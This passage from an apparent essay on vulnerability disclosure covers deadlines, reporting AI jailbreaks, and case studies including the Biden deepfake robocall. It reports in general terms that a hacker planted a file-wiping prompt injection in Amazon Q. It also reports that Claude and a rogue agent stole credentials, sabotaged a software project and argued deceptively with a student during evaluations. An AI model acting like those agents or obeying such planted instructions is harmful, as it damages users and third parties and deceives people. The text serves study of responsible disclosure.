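| Anthropic | 90 days | From January 1, 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others | 7 days |

Google's reason for the seven-day rule is that attackers compromise more devices or accounts each day the flaw stays secret. A week may be too short to fix the flaw, but it is long enough for the vendor to publish advice, such as turning off the affected service.

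The ordinary deadlines can also be extended. CERT/CC waits longer if a fix requires changing a technical standard, and Anthropic negotiates a schedule for software that is hard to update. Anthropic admitted that it had not yet published some serious flaws already past its 90-day deadline, so a written deadline doesn't guarantee publication.

### Why researchers set deadlines

Researchers have long argued about whether to wait for the vendor. Under full disclosure, they publish everything immediately. This lets users protect themselves and makes the flaw hard to ignore, but it also alerts attackers before a fix exists. Never publishing is the opposite extreme. It is safe only if no attacker finds the flaw independently, and it gives the vendor little reason to hurry. HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* reports that earlier research found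 neither extreme is best for society. CERT/CC adds that researchers who have no orderly way to publish often feel they must publish anyway to force the vendor to act.

The best evidence for deadlines comes from Project Zero (2019), whose page includes figures up to July 2025. Before setting deadlines, its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed. After the team added a 14-day extension to its 90-day deadline in February 2015, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the extension, for a total of about 97%.

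Project Zero gives no comparable rate for the earlier period, so we can't tell how much of this is due to the deadlines. A hobbyist also shouldn't expect the same response as a Google team. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have dealt with its reports at the expense of reports that came without a deadline.

Shorter deadlines have drawbacks too. CERT/CC considers 45 days hard enough for a large organization to meet and doubts that less time would help. Vendors that Project Zero consulted worried that engineers would fix a minor flaw with a deadline before a serious flaw that had none, or would stop trying to meet a deadline that seemed impossible. Project Zero is therefore cutting its deadline in stages.

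### Where AI flaws don't fit

The process depends on the tester knowing whom to tell. Piao and colleagues found that only 46 of 264 AI vendors acknowledged AI flaws in their disclosure programs and took steps to encourage reports. In their work on FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know about the reporting routes OpenAI and Anthropic already offered.

A developer may not respond to a report even when it is sent to the right address. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply when he emailed xAI's safety address in October 2025 about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may fear that a record of the report would later help someone sue them for negligence, but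 they have no direct evidence that this explains xAI's silence. One unanswered email doesn't show how often the company ignores reports, though missing even one about a chemical weapon is serious.

A deadline also works best if the vendor can meet it, which may be impossible for a flaw like prompt injection. Project Zero had a milder version of this problem, because it often had to argue with vendors about whether a flaw was fixed. Under its new policy, the publication date no longer depends on whether the flaw is fixed. This rule would also suit AI flaws. The tester would set the date when she sends the report, and decide how much detail to release when she sees how well the attack still works.

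She shouldn't be too quick to accept that a vendor can do nothing. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

If the flaw affects several companies' models, she has to decide whether to tell them all. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more of filling in forms. Wider sharing also makes leaks more likely. If each of twelve recipients has a 2% chance of leaking the report, and they leak independently, the chance that at least one does is

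1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.22

Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with other affected organizations, partly for this reason. CERT/CC shares them with anyone it trusts who can help with the solution. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that under OpenAI's plan for flaws that AI finds in software, the maintainers decide who learns first. Project Zero's caution makes sense when one vendor writes the fix for everybody, but it makes less sense for a jailbreak that works on six companies' models, because each company has to fix its own. The tester should usually accept the risk of a leak and tell all six on the same day.

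The tester should state how many times she tried the attack and how often it worked, along with the model version, the settings and the date, because an engineer who tries it once and sees it fail may close the report. An unreliable attack can still get a fast response. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found an attack on ChatGPT Agent that worked about half the time, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day.

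Variation in an AI system's responses also makes it harder to confirm a fix. Suppose an attack worked one time in ten, and the tester tries it ten times after the vendor announces a fix. If the fix did nothing, there is still a 35% chance that all ten attempts fail. She needs 29 straight failures to bring that chance below 5%.

### A standard report and a shared center

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes remedies for several of these problems. According to Stanford HAI, the paper recommends a standard template for reporting AI flaws and good-faith guidelines for outside testers to follow. MIT News, summarizing a Wired article, adds that large AI companies would provide infrastructure for outsiders who report flaws, and that a shared system would pass reports between companies.

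*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* describes how a shared disclosure center could tag each report it receives, so that organizations could subscribe to the tags that concern them. For example, Meta could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency could subscribe to all reports tagged as cybersecurity risks.

In July 2026, some of the same researchers released FLARE-AI, a working version of the report form. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves sexual material of children. If the last answer is yes, the form doesn't accept the material and directs the reporter to the authorities. Otherwise, the reporter must fill in six fields and can fill in up to thirty.

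Longpre and colleagues found that existing forms for reporting flaws had between 7 and 53 fields. The length is a compromise, because reporters wanted short forms and recipients wanted detail. Developers said they needed to know the model's version, where the user was, and whether the user had reached the model through the company's website or someone else's product, but most forms collected only the model's name. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms included a question about whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, which recipients considered critical for deciding what to handle first. A report on a live demonstration should also list everyone the demonstration affected and whether the tester has told them.

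FLARE-AI's most useful function is delivering reports, but it can't yet do this for most recipients. Reporters can choose from dozens of recipients. At launch, the system delivered reports to only a few of them and produced a file for reporters to send to the rest themselves.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to judge how serious each jailbreak is, because developers now rate jailbreaks of their own models and have reason to understate the danger. It would also notify every affected developer at once and publish how long each took to respond. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already agreed to share such information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but outsiders can't see how much they use the agreement.

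### Where to report an AI flaw in late 2026

A tester who finds an ordinary security flaw can report it through the vendor's bug bounty or security address. Jailbreaks are harder to report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to do so. Anthropic required a non-disclosure agreement for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI required one for its biology bounty. Anthropic's terms barred researchers from discussing jailbreaks without its consent, even after it had fixed them. It is unclear whether researchers bound by such an agreement may warn another developer whose model has the same flaw.

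Anthropic has a more open program for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit one without signing an agreement, tell other affected vendors, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the US government had reportedly cut off access to Fable 5 over its cyber abilities. The program shows that a developer can accept dangerous reports without requiring permanent secrecy.

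Google offers a thumbs-down button on each response. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried it but received no acknowledgment and had no space to describe the method behind a jailbreak. The button may be adequate for reporting one offensive answer, but not for reporting a technique that defeats the safeguards across many topics.

If the vendor has no suitable channel, the tester can ask CERT/CC for help, although it may decline the case. She can also submit a report to a public database that covers any company's system, such as the AI Incident Database or the OECD's AI incident monitor. These reports help the public and researchers see patterns, but the databases can't fix the system. An entry may also become public, so she should file one only when she is ready to publish.

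### How much of the method to publish

A tester can publish anything from the fact that a flaw exists to text that anyone can paste into a chatbot to exploit it. In 2025, Project Zero began announcing flaws within about a week of reporting them to the vendor. It names the vendor, the product and the disclosure deadline, but withholds technical details. Willis (2025) called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers." On November 3, 2026, for example, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed flaws in Apple's image software that the team had reported four days earlier.

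An alert about an AI product can reveal how to attack it. If a tester announces that hidden text in an email makes an assistant forward files, she has published most of the method. She could instead say that she has reported a way to make the assistant leak private data.

The main argument for withholding the working text is that people can copy and use it without any skill. Project Zero publishes code that demonstrates flaws, but it argues that attackers would usually have to do substantial further work before they could harm anyone with it. That is reasonable for a bug that is only one part of an attack, but a jailbreak is often a complete attack that needs only a chatbot account. CERT/CC made a similar distinction in 2000, when it adopted its 45-day rule but continued to withhold working attack code, as Government Technology reported.

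But when a finding is kept secret, other researchers can't check it, companies with similar products can't test their own defenses, and the vendor can call a serious flaw minor without much fear of contradiction. Attackers may also find the method themselves, which is why Project Zero and Anthropic are shortening their deadlines. An agreement to keep even fixed jailbreaks secret protects the developer's reputation at least as much as the public, although a jailbreak that one company has blocked may still work on another's model.

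The tester can avoid most of these problems by limiting who gets the full details. She sends the working text to every affected vendor and to an independent expert who can verify it. Her public report gives the success rate, the number of attempts, the model version and the harm, and describes the technique in general terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave similarly propose keeping full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but letting researchers publish a high-level account after a fix or a reasonable period.

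Disclosure is harder when the vendor denies that there is a flaw. If a vendor refuses to fix something, Project Zero publishes the technical details and treats the flaw as an ordinary bug. That policy would do little harm with a chatbot that can be provoked into swearing, but it would be reckless with a jailbreak that produces plans for a chemical weapon, because the plans are dangerous whether or not the vendor admits the flaw. In that case, having an independent expert confirm the flaw is a better answer to the denial than publishing the prompt.

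### How quickly Anthropic and AISI told people

The 2026 incidents show how long disclosure took when the evaluators had not planned to affect anyone.

| Step | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| First known action against outsiders | April | July 25 |
| Discovery | July 23–24 | July 28 |
| Notice to those affected | From July 27; two of three organizations reached by July 30 | GitHub before publication, then users with GitHub's help |
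| Publication | July 30 | August 4 |

Anthropic began its review on a Thursday, stopped its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and had identified all three incidents by Friday. It notified the victims on Monday. Over the weekend, they didn't know Claude had taken passwords and keys, so they couldn't replace them. Anthropic doesn't explain the gap, and it may have needed the time to work out whom to contact. The delay before the review was longer, because the first incident happened in April and nobody noticed it for about three months.

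Anthropic published three days after the notices, while it was still trying to reach the third organization. Publishing then was defensible because Anthropic named none of the victims and withheld most of the records to protect them. Other developers also needed the warning so they could search their own records. But the third organization could have read the news without realizing it was one of the victims, so Anthropic still had a duty to keep trying to reach it.

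AISI published a week after it discovered its incident, and it told GitHub before publishing. GitHub was neither the vendor of the models nor the main target, but it worked with AISI to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had dealt with, which AISI couldn't have done alone. Anyone whose demonstration touches a platform should tell the platform early for the same reasons.

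One of those users was Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, who had warned the maintainer about the malicious code. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, two accounts then argued with him, and he began to doubt his conclusions. He didn't realize he was arguing with AI agents. AISI's public report named neither him nor the project, which protected their privacy but also meant that he needed to be told directly. AISI contacted both him and the maintainer.

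### What a planned demonstration should do faster

Someone who plans a demonstration knows in advance whom it will touch, so she has no excuse for a delay of three days, let alone three months. She can write the notices before the test starts and check that she has a working address for everyone. For a test of the email assistant on volunteers' real inboxes, a reasonable timetable would be:

| When | What the tester does |
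|---|---|
| Before the test | Writes the notices, drafts the report, and finds a contact at every vendor that may be affected |
| The same day | Tells each volunteer what happened, what data she saw and how to have it deleted; sends the vendors the full method |
| Within a week | Announces that she has reported a flaw, if she can do so without revealing how it works |
| Day 15 | Asks CERT/CC for help if a vendor hasn't replied |
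| Day 45 | Publishes the finding, without the working text if the attack still succeeds |

If criminals are already using the attack, she should shorten the wait to a week and concentrate on how users can protect themselves. If a vendor has begun a change but needs more time to finish it, she can extend the deadline, but she should agree on a new date.

If the volunteers know each other, she may have to wait a few hours before notifying them, because the first person she tells could warn the rest. She can then tell everyone when the last one has finished, so it is better to run the test in an afternoon than over a month.

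## Judging demonstrations carried out on an unwitting public

Steve Kramer, an American political consultant, sent a fake recording of the president to thousands of voters in about an hour. He told them 36 days later that he had meant it as a warning about AI. His case is unusually well documented because a federal regulator, a criminal jury and a civil court have each judged it, with different results.

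### The Biden robocall

On Sunday, January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, people in the state started getting a recorded call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. The voice told them to "save your vote for the November election". This was misleading, because anyone who voted in the primary could still vote in November.

Kramer wrote the script and got a New Orleans magician to make the recording for $150. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone services, later reconstructed the evening from company records and interviews. Its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reports that a calling company placed 9,581 calls for Kramer, finishing at 7:12 p.m. He had first asked for around 25,000. He told investigators that he had sent the message to 5,000 people, so either many of them got more than one call or he didn't know how many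 people he had exposed.

The calls displayed the personal cellphone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former state party chair who had nothing to do with them (Ramer and Swenson, 2024, *Fake AI-generated Biden robocalls orchestrator faces $6m fine and criminal charges*). The recording also told people to call her number if they wanted no more calls. New Hampshire was holding its primary in defiance of the national party, and Biden had not put his name on the ballot, so Sullivan was helping run his supporters' campaign to write it in.

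Sullivan was out to dinner when strangers began phoning her. She went home and spent that evening and all of the next day trying to correct the message before the polls opened. On Monday morning she reported the calls to the state attorney general's office. A planner who listed only voters as the people affected would have overlooked her. Kramer, however, told investigators that using her number was "a deliberate move".

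### Thirty-six days of silence

Reporters picked up the story almost at once. On Monday morning Kramer texted the magician a link to an article about the calls, with the message "shhhhhhh". According to the magician's declaration in a later lawsuit, Kramer also told him nobody could trace the calls. On February 23 the magician went public and said Kramer had asked him to delete their emails. Kramer accepted responsibility three days later.

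He then told the Associated Press that he had wanted to give the country a wake-up call about AI. "Maybe I'm a villain today," he said, but he thought democracy would be better for it. At his trial the next year, he testified that he kept hearing from people who were using AI in campaigns. He said the lack of rules worried him, so he had made it his New Year's resolution to do something.

Some evidence suggests that Kramer meant it. He told investigators that he chose Sullivan partly for her media contacts and expected her to make a fuss. That choice makes more sense if he wanted news coverage than if he hoped to keep voters at home without anyone noticing. But he had also done work for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, although both Kramer and the Phillips campaign said the campaign knew nothing about the calls.

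His silence is harder to reconcile with an intent to warn. A person can warn the public anonymously, but the public has to find out that it was a warning. Kramer could have sent an unsigned note to a newspaper on Monday morning. He also had the list of numbers, a company ready to dial them, and about a day and a half before the polls opened, so he could have used a second call to tell everyone that the first was fake. Instead, he left Sullivan to tell them. Debriefing is rarely so easy, and here it would have undone most of the harm.

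### The comparison with airport security

In a podcast interview two days after he came forward, Kramer compared himself to someone who gets through airport security and turns out to work for a security agency. The comparison is useful because covert tests of that kind are widely accepted.

A tester at an airport has permission from whoever runs the screening. She tries to fool screeners, who are paid to catch her and know that such tests happen. She carries nothing that can hurt anyone, and she tells the screeners' managers the result so that they can fix the problem. Kramer had no permission from the phone carriers, the state's election officials, Biden or Sullivan. He tried to fool voters, who have no duty to check whether they are really hearing the president. He was more like someone who tries to show how easy it is to impersonate an airline by calling passengers the night before and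 telling them their flight has moved, which would cause some of them to miss it.

Kramer described what he did as "innocuous". He disputed that the calls had reduced turnout and pointed out that Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. But we can't tell from a winning margin how many people stayed at home. If one call in a hundred kept somebody from voting, about 96 votes would have been lost, too few to notice in the result.

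The argument also undermines his demonstration. The message was good evidence that cloned voices threaten elections only if it persuaded people, and in that case it wasn't innocuous. To find out whether it did, he would have had to ask some of the recipients afterwards, and the FCC's long account of his preparations includes no plan to do so.

### What he could have shown without the voters

Kramer's best defense is that he proved how cheap it had become to impersonate a president. One man with $150 and a few days had put a convincing imitation into thousands of homes. That was worth knowing in early 2024, but he could have shown most of it without involving any voters.

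Kramer could have shown that an amateur could clone the voice by playing the recording to journalists. Testing whether people believe such a call requires human subjects, but they can be volunteers, as in the Reuters phishing test, and the recording could concern an invented election. Volunteers might be more suspicious than ordinary voters, but Kramer collected no data from ordinary voters.

The episode did expose a weakness in the telephone system. Carriers label each call to show how sure they are that the caller has a right to the number. The FCC (2024) found that the carrier, Lingo Telecom, had given Kramer's calls the highest label, which made it harder for other companies to spot the false number. Lingo later paid $1 million to settle and agreed to check its customers more thoroughly. The weakness has nothing to do with AI, and a carrier could have found it by testing its checks with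 a few phones whose owners had agreed.

The one remaining question is whether real voters would stay away from a real election, and only a live test could answer it. Nobody should run that test on people who haven't agreed to it, because each success would keep someone from voting.

### How the FCC decided what he intended

The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which prohibits displaying misleading caller information with the intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. His violation was therefore displaying someone else's phone number, and the cloned voice was evidence of his intent in doing so.

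Fraud traditionally has five elements: a statement is false, it concerns something important, the speaker knows it is false, the speaker intends to deceive, and a victim acts on it. The Act requires only an *intent* to defraud, so the FCC didn't need to establish the fifth element by finding someone who had stayed at home because of the statement.

It found that the recording falsely implied that Biden had made it, that voting in the primary would use up a vote people needed in November, and that calling Sullivan's number would take them off the list. Kramer knew these claims were false. He also wanted people to believe them, since he had asked for Biden's voice and included one of Biden's favorite words.

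The FCC found that Kramer meant to harm voters by talking them out of voting and to harm Sullivan by subjecting her to a stream of calls. The finding about Sullivan is stronger, because Kramer told investigators that automated calls always bring complaints and that he had expected her to get them. The finding about voters depends more on inference, since he said he wanted people to notice the calls and be alarmed. Still, a consultant who writes a persuasive message against voting and sends it to likely voters must at least accept that some of them will follow it.

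The FCC distinguished what Kramer intended from why he intended it. He may have wanted to warn the country, but he meant to deceive voters, and his plan would have failed if nobody could have mistaken the voice for Biden's. Anyone who fools strangers for a good cause has the same problem under a law against intentional deception. The appeals court treated Morris similarly when it required prosecutors to prove that he intended the access, regardless of what he hoped the worm would teach people.

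Nobody argued the opposite case to the FCC. Kramer confirmed by email that he had received notice of the proposed fine but filed no defense.

### The six million dollars

FCC staff checked 3,000 of the 9,581 calls and confirmed that each had displayed Sullivan's number. The agency applied its usual rate for mass spoofing cases, $1,000 a call, and then doubled it:

3,000 × $1,000 × 2 = $6,000,000

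At the same rate, all 9,581 calls would have cost him about $19 million. The legal maximum was $14,067 a call, or roughly $42 million for the 3,000 that staff had checked. The FCC said it uses a sample because checking every call takes time and a smaller penalty can still punish and deter.

It gave three reasons for the doubling: Kramer had acted intentionally, caused substantial harm, and behaved egregiously. In finding his behavior egregious, it counted both his lack of remorse and his public claims that his actions were justified against him. Commissioner Simington, who had approved the proposed fine in May 2024, dissented from the final order that September without a statement.

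### The acquittal

New Hampshire prosecutors first brought 26 charges against Kramer in four counties. NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* reported that he faced 22 at his trial in June 2025: 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. He could have gone to prison for decades. Kramer admitted organizing the calls, which he told the jurors were a warning about AI. On June 13 the jury found him not guilty on every count.

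The jurors may have accepted the warning as an excuse, but they didn't have to explain their verdict, and they had also heard a defense that had nothing to do with AI. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Kramer argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had refused to recognize its date, so the law on voter suppression didn't apply. The party did eventually seat the state's delegates at its convention, which weakens that argument. But a juror could still have had a reasonable doubt that the law applied without thinking that anyone has a right to test deepfakes on voters. Biden's absence from the ballot may also have made some jurors wonder whether Kramer had impersonated a "candidate".

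### The voters' lawsuit

In March 2024, the League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan group that encourages people to vote, and three voters who had received the call sued Kramer and the three companies that helped to send it. The companies settled, and Kramer never appeared in court.

In a 2025 *Report and Recommendation*, Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire recommended ruling against Steve Kramer on all four claims, which were brought under the Voting Rights Act, the federal law on automated calls, and two state laws on political messages. Judge Steven McAuliffe accepted her recommendations, The Center Square reported, and entered judgment on November 21, 2025.

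All three voters had realized that the call was fake, and all three had voted. Saint-Marc still treated them as victims of an unlawful attempt to stop them. A demonstrator therefore can't count on the defense that nobody fell for it. Each voter was entitled to $500 under the federal law and $2,000 under the state laws, and Saint-Marc tripled the sum because Kramer had acted knowingly:

($500 + $2,000) × 3 = $7,500

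The total for the three was $22,500. The court also banned Kramer from running similar calls anywhere in the United States. One of the bans covers election robocalls that falsely attribute words to someone without that person's express consent. Kramer could still make a recording with a politician who agreed to it, but the other bans would stop him from using it to mislead voters.

The acquittal didn't prevent any of this. The civil claims rested on different laws, and the plaintiffs had to show only that their account was more likely true than not, while prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. But Kramer told reporters that he had ignored the suit because he had already won his criminal trial, and that he would pay neither the voters nor the FCC.

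Kramer didn't respond to the FCC or the civil court, so neither weighed a defense. A court treats a defendant who doesn't respond as having conceded the facts. Only the jury heard him explain himself in person, under questioning, and it acquitted him. Someone who finds his explanation convincing can fairly cite the acquittal. But the jury considered only whether he had committed two particular crimes, and he could have treated nearly ten thousand strangers badly without committing either.

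### Whether the calls changed the rules

The dates don't support Kramer's boldest defense, his claim on the podcast that the regulations "would have never changed" without the calls. If he were right, some people might forgive him for confusing a few hundred voters.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 16, 2023 | The FCC opens an inquiry into AI and robocalls |
| January 16, 2024 | 26 state attorneys general ask it to treat every AI-generated voice as "artificial" |
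| January 21 | Kramer's calls go out |
| January 31 | The FCC's chairwoman proposes using existing law against AI-voiced robocalls |
| February 2 | The FCC adopts a ruling to that effect, and releases it on February 8 |
| February 23 | The magician identifies Kramer |
| February 26 | Kramer comes forward and explains himself |

Federal law has long required callers to get consent before using an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2023), which opened the inquiry two months before the calls, took the position that the requirement covered AI-generated voices. The State Attorneys General (2024) agreed and asked the FCC not to let companies argue that a sufficiently advanced AI was equivalent to a live human caller. A telephone industry group had also asked for clear guidance.

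The February ruling confirmed that position. Cooley's *FCC* (2024) explains that the agency could not have made a new rule this way because it had not yet gone through the required public procedure. The ruling itself, the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), reports that no commenter had opposed its conclusions. Kramer's calls did not change what the law meant, and the FCC would probably have confirmed its view eventually without them.

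The calls may well have made the agency move faster. The chairwoman announced her proposal ten days after them, according to a client alert from the law firm Brownstein. The ruling cites a news report about the calls, and one commissioner, Geoffrey Starks, gave them as his first example of the danger. Comments on the inquiry had closed only five days before the calls, and agencies can take months or years to act on an inquiry. Kramer can therefore claim some credit for the timing, though nobody can say how much.

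He can't claim that his warning persuaded anyone at the FCC, because the commissioners adopted the ruling 24 days before he explained what the calls were for. They were responding to what looked like an attack, and the calls would have had the same effect on the ruling if he had only wanted Biden to lose.

It is also unclear how much the ruling will do to prevent fakes like Kramer's. Cooley doubts that it will stop people from imitating voices in political campaigns, because the law exempts many noncommercial calls. The civil court found that Kramer had broken this law, but he wasn't there to argue for an exemption.

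The FCC later proposed that callers disclose AI-generated voices and that political advertisers on radio and television disclose AI-generated content. Neither proposal had been adopted when Donald Trump won the presidency, and by December 2025, Insurance Journal reported, the agency was showing signs of moving toward looser regulation. Several states have passed laws against fake recordings of candidates. Kramer's calls may have helped supporters of those laws, but legislators had other examples to cite. The FCC's chairwoman mentioned one from the summer before, when a rival's campaign circulated AI-altered images of Trump.

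### The destructive prompt in Amazon's coding assistant

A live test is easier to defend when the flaw is in a company's own release process, because an outsider can't build a copy of that process to test. In July 2025, for example, a hacker used such a flaw to insert an instruction into Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant. The instruction told the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud data.

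404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* broke the story, reporting that Amazon included the hacker's commands in a public release. The hacker claimed to be exposing the company's "security theater". According to Fortune (2025), the altered version passed Amazon's checks and was available to users for two days.

Nobody seems to have lost anything, which AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) attributes to the hacker's mistake in formatting the instruction. An Amazon spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant* said the change had affected no customer resources.

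The hacker did find something important, because a company that gives an AI assistant access to its customers' machines should not ship a stranger's instructions to it. But any unauthorized text in the public release would have exposed the problem, even a sentence that did nothing. The hacker chose text that would have destroyed people's work if it had worked as written, which put every user at risk without making the proof any stronger.

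Perhaps the formatting mistake was deliberate. If so, the hacker deserves some credit, but users would have to take a stranger's word for it. Even then, it would be a poor safeguard, because someone at Amazon might have fixed the formatting without reading the instruction closely. If the mistake was an accident, the users were lucky. If the hacker had used a harmless sentence instead, nobody would have to guess whether the mistake was deliberate.

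The hacker also didn't have permission. Amazon kept the code in public repositories where outsiders could legitimately propose changes, but that invitation was to improve the product, not to sabotage it. If the instruction had worked, the hacker would have come very close to violating the damage provision of US computer-crime law.

The hacker reportedly also wanted to see whether Amazon would admit to the problem. McLaughlin, writing for The Information, concluded that Amazon failed that test. This may be too harsh. Amazon removed the instruction on July 18, five days before 404 Media's report, and AWSInsider gives July 19 as the date on Amazon's security bulletin. If customers could read the bulletin that day, Amazon told them before the press did. Either way, the hacker could have tested Amazon's honesty just as well with the harmless sentence, because customers would want to know that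 a stranger had altered the product, whatever the change did.

Amazon changed its guidelines for handling outside contributions the same day it removed the instruction. As with the FCC's ruling, the improvement came before the public heard any mention of a warning.

### The cases side by side

The Reuters phishing test and GAO's covert audit of chatbots make a useful contrast because both dealt with serious misuse and relied on some secrecy.

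| Question | Biden robocall | Amazon Q instruction | Reuters phishing test | GAO chatbot audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was it needed? | Mostly not, since journalists and volunteers would have done | A live release perhaps, but not a destructive instruction | Yes, to see whether older people would click | Yes, to see how the companies treat an ordinary customer |
| Who consented? | Nobody | Nobody | 108 volunteers, without knowing the exact purpose | No member of the public took part |
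| Who gave permission? | Nobody | Nobody, for a change of this kind | A university ethics board approved the plan | A member of Congress requested the work, but the companies did not know |
| What limited the harm? | Only the length of the call list | A formatting mistake | A click led to an explanation, not a scam | Staff planned attacks but carried out none |
| Who heard, and when? | The public, after 36 days and an exposure by someone else | A news outlet reported the hacker's account five days after the fix | Volunteers who clicked, at once | The public, in a report with dangerous details removed |

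In the two better cases, the test could succeed completely without hurting anyone. A volunteer who fell for the Reuters email saw an explanation, and any workable plan a chatbot produced for GAO went into a government file. But Kramer's message could succeed only if someone lost a vote, and the Amazon instruction only if someone lost their files. A planner can check for this by imagining that the demonstration goes exactly as she hopes and asking who would be worse off.

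The better cases also had someone outside the team who knew the plan in advance. That isn't enough by itself, since the researchers in the Zurich experiment on Reddit departed from the plan their ethics committee had seen. But an outsider who knew the plan can give some independent support to a demonstrator's account of her motives. By his own account, Kramer didn't tell even the magician or the calling company what he was doing, so nobody could confirm afterwards that he had planned a warning from the start.

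### Whether calling it a warning ever helped

Kramer's explanation probably hurt him with the FCC, and it didn't help him in the civil case. Saint-Marc thought Kramer was likely to do it again, "given his attitude", and recommended the ban partly for that reason. The jury may have been more sympathetic, but we can't tell from its verdict whether the warning or the straw poll persuaded it. Morris's educational purpose didn't prevent his conviction, though it may have helped keep him out of prison.

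Regulators and courts have good reason to give such explanations little weight when they come late, because an honest demonstrator who waits until someone exposes her sounds the same as a dishonest one. Before the first call, Kramer could have left a lawyer a written statement of his purpose and the date he planned to reveal it. That would have made his sincerity much easier to believe, but the voters still would not have consented, and a careful lawyer would have told him not to make the calls.
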